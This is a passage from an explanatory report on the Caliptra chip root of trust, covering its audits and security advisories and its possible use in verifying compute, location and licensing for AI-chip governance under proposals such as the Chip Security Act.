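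### Post-quantum signatures

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out P-384 private keys from their public keys and forge every certificate in the chain, beginning with the manufacturer's, without physical access to a chip. Version 2.1 therefore has separate DPE commands for P-384 and for ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme that the US government standardised to resist quantum computers. The specification lists the same numeric code for both commands, presumably by mistake.

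An ML-DSA public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, compared with 96 bytes for each under P-384. An ML-DSA certificate can be too big for the mailbox, so Caliptra can write the response directly to the SoC's memory or return it in pieces.

A verifier has to require a valid ML-DSA chain, even when the chip has both schemes. If the verifier accepted either one, an attacker would forge whichever is weaker.

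### The 2023 audit

Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra before its first full release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. In NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), which gives the version as 0.9, Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings: two high risk, five medium, six low and thirteen informational. Eleven concerned the DPE.

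One of the high-risk findings was a flaw that broke the separation between contexts. When a client derived a new context, the DPE changed settings in the parent, and those settings affected the keys of the parent's other children. An attacker could derive a new context between a component's calls to CertifyKey and Sign. The component would then sign with a different key from the one in its certificate, so a verifier would reject an honest device.

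A medium-risk flaw could have produced false evidence. DestroyContext removed a context but left its children pointing to the empty slot in the table. If another locality's context later filled that slot, it became the parent of a child that was not derived from it. Certificates and signatures for the child could then be based on the new parent's measurements. A related sequence of commands let an attacker destroy other localities' contexts.

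Context handles also leaked through timing. The DPE took longer to compare a submitted handle with the stored one when more of the leading bytes matched. In ideal conditions, an attacker could find a 16-byte handle in at most 4,096 attempts by testing 256 values for each byte, compared with up to 2^128 attempts by blind guessing. The attacker could impersonate only components in the same locality, because the DPE checked localities separately.

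The auditors found several ways to fill the context table, which had 24 slots shared by all localities. They suggested limiting how many slots each locality could use. Caliptra's limits apply to each privilege level, which addresses the danger to PL0 but is coarser than limiting each locality.

The other high-risk flaw was in the ROM. A malicious SoC could interfere with the hardware that computes hashes, so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but loaded a malicious one. No measurement from the layers above that firmware could then have been trusted.

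The auditors had to work from an outdated draft, revision 0.6 of the DPE specification, because the current one was available only to Trusted Computing Group members. Revision 0.13 came out for public review after they had finished. The audit is good evidence about bugs in the code at the time, but it can't show that Caliptra conforms to the later revision.

The Caliptra team had dealt with all 26 findings by 13 October 2023, and the auditors checked the results. For one finding, the team documented the behaviour instead of changing it. Caliptra does not replace a context handle when a command fails, because the error response has no room for a new handle and the client would lose its context if the old one stopped working. The auditors accepted this partly because Caliptra did not use encrypted sessions, where replacing handles helps to prevent replayed commands.

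### Later reviews and advisories

According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra's hardware design, ROM and firmware have been audited under the Open Compute Project's security review programme. The 2023 audit under that programme did not cover the hardware design, so the slides imply at least one further review. The Caliptra project also issues its own security advisories, including several from 2026 about version 2.

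The most serious flaw for attestation affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 in subsystem mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835*, the ROM failed to check a memory address during a firmware update, so an attacker could alter the firmware after the ROM had verified it. Attestation would still report the hash of the original image, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026). The attacker must first compromise the MCU's firmware and have access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can reach. Manufacturers can't rewrite the ROM in a finished chip, so affected chips need some other protection, such as restricted access to that memory.

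In another advisory, the runtime did not check the memory address to which the new post-quantum ML-DSA DPE command writes a large response. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) rates this as medium severity because a privileged local attacker could use it to put Caliptra out of service but not to read secrets. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw that let an attacker with access to the manufacturer's signing service use a valid debug token on the wrong chip.

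## Checking the evidence and using it to govern AI chips

A verifier works through six checks on the evidence from a Caliptra chip:

1. It sends the device a new random number as a challenge. If no answer comes, the chip may simply be off or disconnected. An answer to an earlier challenge could be a recording, so the verifier rejects it.
2. It follows the certificates from the leaf up to the manufacturer's root certificate. The device supplies most of the chain, but the verifier has to get the root from the manufacturer by a route that the device's owner can't tamper with. A broken chain may mean a counterfeit chip, or a genuine one with a missing certificate.
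3. It checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance because a key leaked. Only the manufacturer can supply most of this information. If its revocation service doesn't answer, the verifier needs a rule for whether to accept the chip anyway.
4. It checks the signature on the challenge against the public key in the leaf. A failure means that the sender doesn't hold the matching private key, that the message changed on the way, or that Caliptra has disabled attestation.
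5. It compares every measurement with a reference value from whoever built that firmware or chose that configuration. A mismatch could come from malware or from last night's legitimate update. A missing entry is as serious as a wrong one, because Caliptra reports only what the SoC submits.
6. It applies its own policy. A device can pass every check so far while running genuine firmware with a known bug, or with debugging switched on. The FMC Alias certificate contains the chip's security state and a hash of the owner's keys, so a policy can cover both.

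Revocation is the weakest of these checks. CHIPS Alliance sets the IDevID certificate to expire at the end of 9999, so a bad one won't expire on its own in any practical timeframe. It recommends that manufacturers run a revocation service but doesn't require one. LDevID certificates have no such service, so an owner must keep a list of the ones it accepts or revoke a certificate higher in the chain.

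Reference values take the most ongoing work because every firmware release needs new ones. A verifier with the source code can compile it and compute the hash itself, if the build gives the same output every time. Caliptra's firmware is open source, but much of the other firmware on a chip may not be, and for closed-source code the verifier has to rely on hashes from the vendor.

Nvidia already runs a check of this kind on its GPUs. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on each server to collect signed measurements from the GPUs. As Nvidia describes it, a remote service compares them with reference values that the company generates when it builds the GPU's boot firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia also operates the services that supply reference values and revocation data, so a customer who uses the result must trust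 Nvidia at nearly every step.

### A regulator checks a meter

Suppose a regulator wants to know about every training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the former US Executive Order 14110. The regulator approves a firmware version that counts an accelerator's operations, and it records that version's hash as a reference value.

When the accelerator starts, its boot code hashes the metering firmware and submits the hash to Caliptra. Later, the regulator sends a challenge. The metering firmware hashes the challenge together with its current count and sends the result to the DPE to be signed. The regulator runs the six checks and finds the approved hash in the leaf certificate.

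The verifier now has good evidence that a genuine chip's boot code reported the approved firmware, and that a client using the resulting key signed this count. The count could still be wrong, because the signature would be valid even if the metering code had an error. Metering also needs a counter that keeps its value through a power cut and that the operator can't reset, which the DPE doesn't provide.

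A verifier can learn little about a training run from one chip's count, even if the count is correct. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, so a developer uses many chips, and 10,000 of them reach it in about 116 days. If the developer submits counts from only 4,000 of them, every signature verifies and every count is correct, but the total is 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

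| What the regulator wants to know | What attestation contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with approved firmware? | Most of the answer | Honest boot code and a trustworthy manufacturer |
| Is the count correct? | The identity of the metering code | Review of that code, and a counter that resists tampering |
| Which model did the chip train? | Nothing by itself | Software that examines the workload |
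| How many chips took part? | A separate identity for each chip | Records of, or limits on, the links between chips |
| Where is the chip? | A key that should exist in only one chip | Timed replies to known servers, or an inspection |
| Do unregistered chips exist? | Nothing | Sales records and inspections |

### Proposals for the missing pieces

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers most of this table. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop and describes many of the designs as open research problems.

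One suggestion for metering is that the chip sign its readings with a key unique to the device. The readings could be counts of clock cycles, as Petrie proposes, since these are easy to track and give a fair idea of how much computation took place. Identifying the workload is harder. A classifier could use the number of accelerators running, how steadily they run and how they communicate, but an operator could add irrelevant work to confuse it.

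*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the operator declares each workload as it loads, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software then checks the model, data and code for the required properties. The scheme assumes tamper-evident secure boot on the chips and processors. It also needs a way to catch an operator who hides certificates or mixes compliant chips with chips that issue none.

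O'Gara and colleagues consider two ways to control the links between accelerators in order to establish how many chips took part in a training run. A manufacturer could build a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Alternatively, each chip could authenticate its neighbours and apply a cap on cluster size that only an authorised body can change. Encrypting the links would help to enforce either scheme, and Nvidia's H100 already encrypts its connection to the host processor. But both schemes assume that large training runs need fast links, so they will do little to restrict training if developers learn to train well across slow ones.

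#### Measuring location by delay

Location is further along because the basic method relies on physics. Servers at known places send the chip challenges and time its signed replies. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives after t milliseconds:

```
distance ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres
```

A chip that replies to a server after 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers give overlapping circles, and the chip is somewhere in the overlap. An owner who delays the replies only makes the circles larger, and a regulator can fail the chip if the overlap includes a forbidden country.

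This bound is loose because internet traffic takes indirect routes and each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres. Tighter estimates assume typical network speeds, so an unusually fast connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that a chip can be located to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building.

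A protected signing key helps most here. O'Gara and colleagues note that the method fails if an owner can read the chip's key and load it onto another chip elsewhere. Caliptra's key vault prevents software from reading the key.

#### Offline licensing

O'Gara and colleagues also describe licences that a chip checks for itself. A licence provider signs a message that permits a certain amount of computation. The message includes the chip's ID, so that no other chip can use the licence, and a serial number that increases with each new licence, so that the chip can reject old ones. The chip verifies the signature, meters its work and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors.

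In licensing, the chip checks a signed message from outside, which is the reverse of attestation. The DPE wouldn't enforce the limit, but attestation could help a provider confirm, before issuing the next licence, that the chip's firmware still contains the code that measures use and enforces the limit.

The 2025 reports by James Petrie and colleagues on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose a more ambitious design, in which a separate, auditable processor monitors the accelerator and enforces rules that the parties can update. A tamper-resistant enclosure contains both the processor and the accelerator. This design addresses what the accelerator does after boot, but it needs much more new hardware than Caliptra.

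### Law and practice in late 2026

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are located. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. The bill cleared a late obstacle on 3 December 2026, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. It wasn't yet law when *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the agreement the next day.

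The act may not require attestation. A version approved by a House committee in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a programme of on-site audits. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists location checks by timed replies and periodic certification, in which American companies state that they still control their chips, with no signature from the chips themselves. Rehman objects that the audits are only "periodic", when inspectors need to arrive unannounced. Huizenga's June amendment, *Chip Security* (2026), would have the department first assess which mechanisms could work.

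Industry statements conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based location checks on H100s. The basic technique therefore seems feasible, but a demonstration is far from proof that it would work on millions of chips whose owners don't cooperate.

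Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date for the requirement. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. The tool estimates GPUs' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

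### Whether AI accelerators contain Caliptra

The link between these plans and Caliptra is mostly potential. O'Gara and colleagues describe their mechanisms in terms of a hardware root of trust, secure boot and trusted execution environments, but don't mention Caliptra or the DPE. The definition in the Chip Security Act doesn't specify a technology.

CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's use cases as supply-chain security, meaning proof that a device runs genuine firmware and a safe way for its owner to configure it. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, presents Caliptra as a source of proof about the protections for confidential workloads. In both cases the evidence reassures the chip's owner or a customer, so using it to enforce rules on the owner would be a new purpose.

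It is also unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists GPUs among Caliptra's targets, and all four founding companies design AI chips, so adoption would be unsurprising, but the public evidence is about other products. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* reports that a root of trust including Caliptra 2.0 is standard in Microsoft's 2025 cloud servers, but not whether the accelerators in those servers have their own. Axiado offers Caliptra as an option in a security chip for server platforms.

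The accelerators with well-documented roots of trust seem to use their makers' own designs. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares Nvidia's Hopper generation, Google's TPU v5p with its Titan security chip, and Microsoft's Cerberus system. Nvidia refers to internal and external roots of trust and TPMs for its GB200 NVL switch systems, but these terms don't identify whose design is used. A regulator who wanted to rely on Caliptra would first have to ask each manufacturer whether its chips include it.

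### Objections to attestation as a governance tool

Even with Caliptra in every accelerator, malware could take over the metering firmware after boot without changing the firmware's measurement, and daily requests for new evidence wouldn't reveal it. A restart would clear malware that lives only in memory, but operators won't want to interrupt a long training run. A better defense is to keep the metering code small and prove it correct, as researchers have done for a DPE. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification for the most critical components but doubt it could cover everything.

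Attacks by the chip's owner are a more difficult problem. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip's package from Caliptra's scope. It includes attacks from outside the package, such as disturbing the power supply, but only strongly recommends that manufacturers add countermeasures. This boundary is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own servers, but in governance the suspect may be a company or state that possesses the chip and has a laboratory and a strong motive to tamper with the chip.

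The usual reply is that attacking many chips would be expensive. Each chip has its own UDS, so opening one doesn't reveal the secrets of the next, and a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to pay for thousands of attacks. This works fairly well for location checks but less well for limits on cluster size, where O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to join separate clusters. They borrow a distinction between adversaries who won't spend much, those who will spend heavily but fear detection, and those who don't care about detection. Caliptra's stated protections are suited to the first group. A regulator would probably also want tamper-evident enclosures and inspections for the second, and the third could stop answering challenges.

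CHIPS Alliance leaves factory security to manufacturers as well. Someone who copied a chip's UDS during production could impersonate the chip later. Version 2.1 can reduce this risk by generating the underlying secret on the chip. After delivery, the owner can also program field entropy, register the resulting LDevID and trust only that identity from then on. This protects an honest owner from a dishonest supplier, but a regulator that distrusts the owner would have to supervise the registration.

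Verifiers also have to trust the manufacturer, whose certificate authority is at the top of the certificate chain. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, or a government could force it to. China, for example, would have little reason to accept an American company's word that American chips were being used in compliance with a treaty. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting another authority endorse a chip's IDevID, LDevID or FMC Alias key. An international inspectorate could examine chips once, endorse their keys and then rely on its own certificates. It would still depend on the manufacturer for firmware, and publishing Caliptra's design doesn't prove that a given chip matches it.

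Older chips will remain outside any such scheme for years. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper GPUs but can attest only the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors have openly sold the H100, a Hopper chip, at a market in Shenzhen despite export controls. O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that work on existing chips because hardware changes can take years to reach production. Inventories and inspections can cover some of the chips that cannot be attested. As old chips wear out or fall behind, the gap should matter less for the largest training runs, although a large enough stock of them could remain useful for a long time.

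Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the last objection, that compulsory location checks would add weaknesses to the chips they are supposed to protect. In reply, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* points to a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding such features voluntarily. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program, which only reads data from the server, so customers can at least see what it collects.

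O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers could use the same mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for example by stopping customers from building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming GPUs. They present this commercial benefit as a reason for industry to cooperate, but customers may object. A rule that requires chips to report to a regulator could also restrict how the manufacturer uses the same data.
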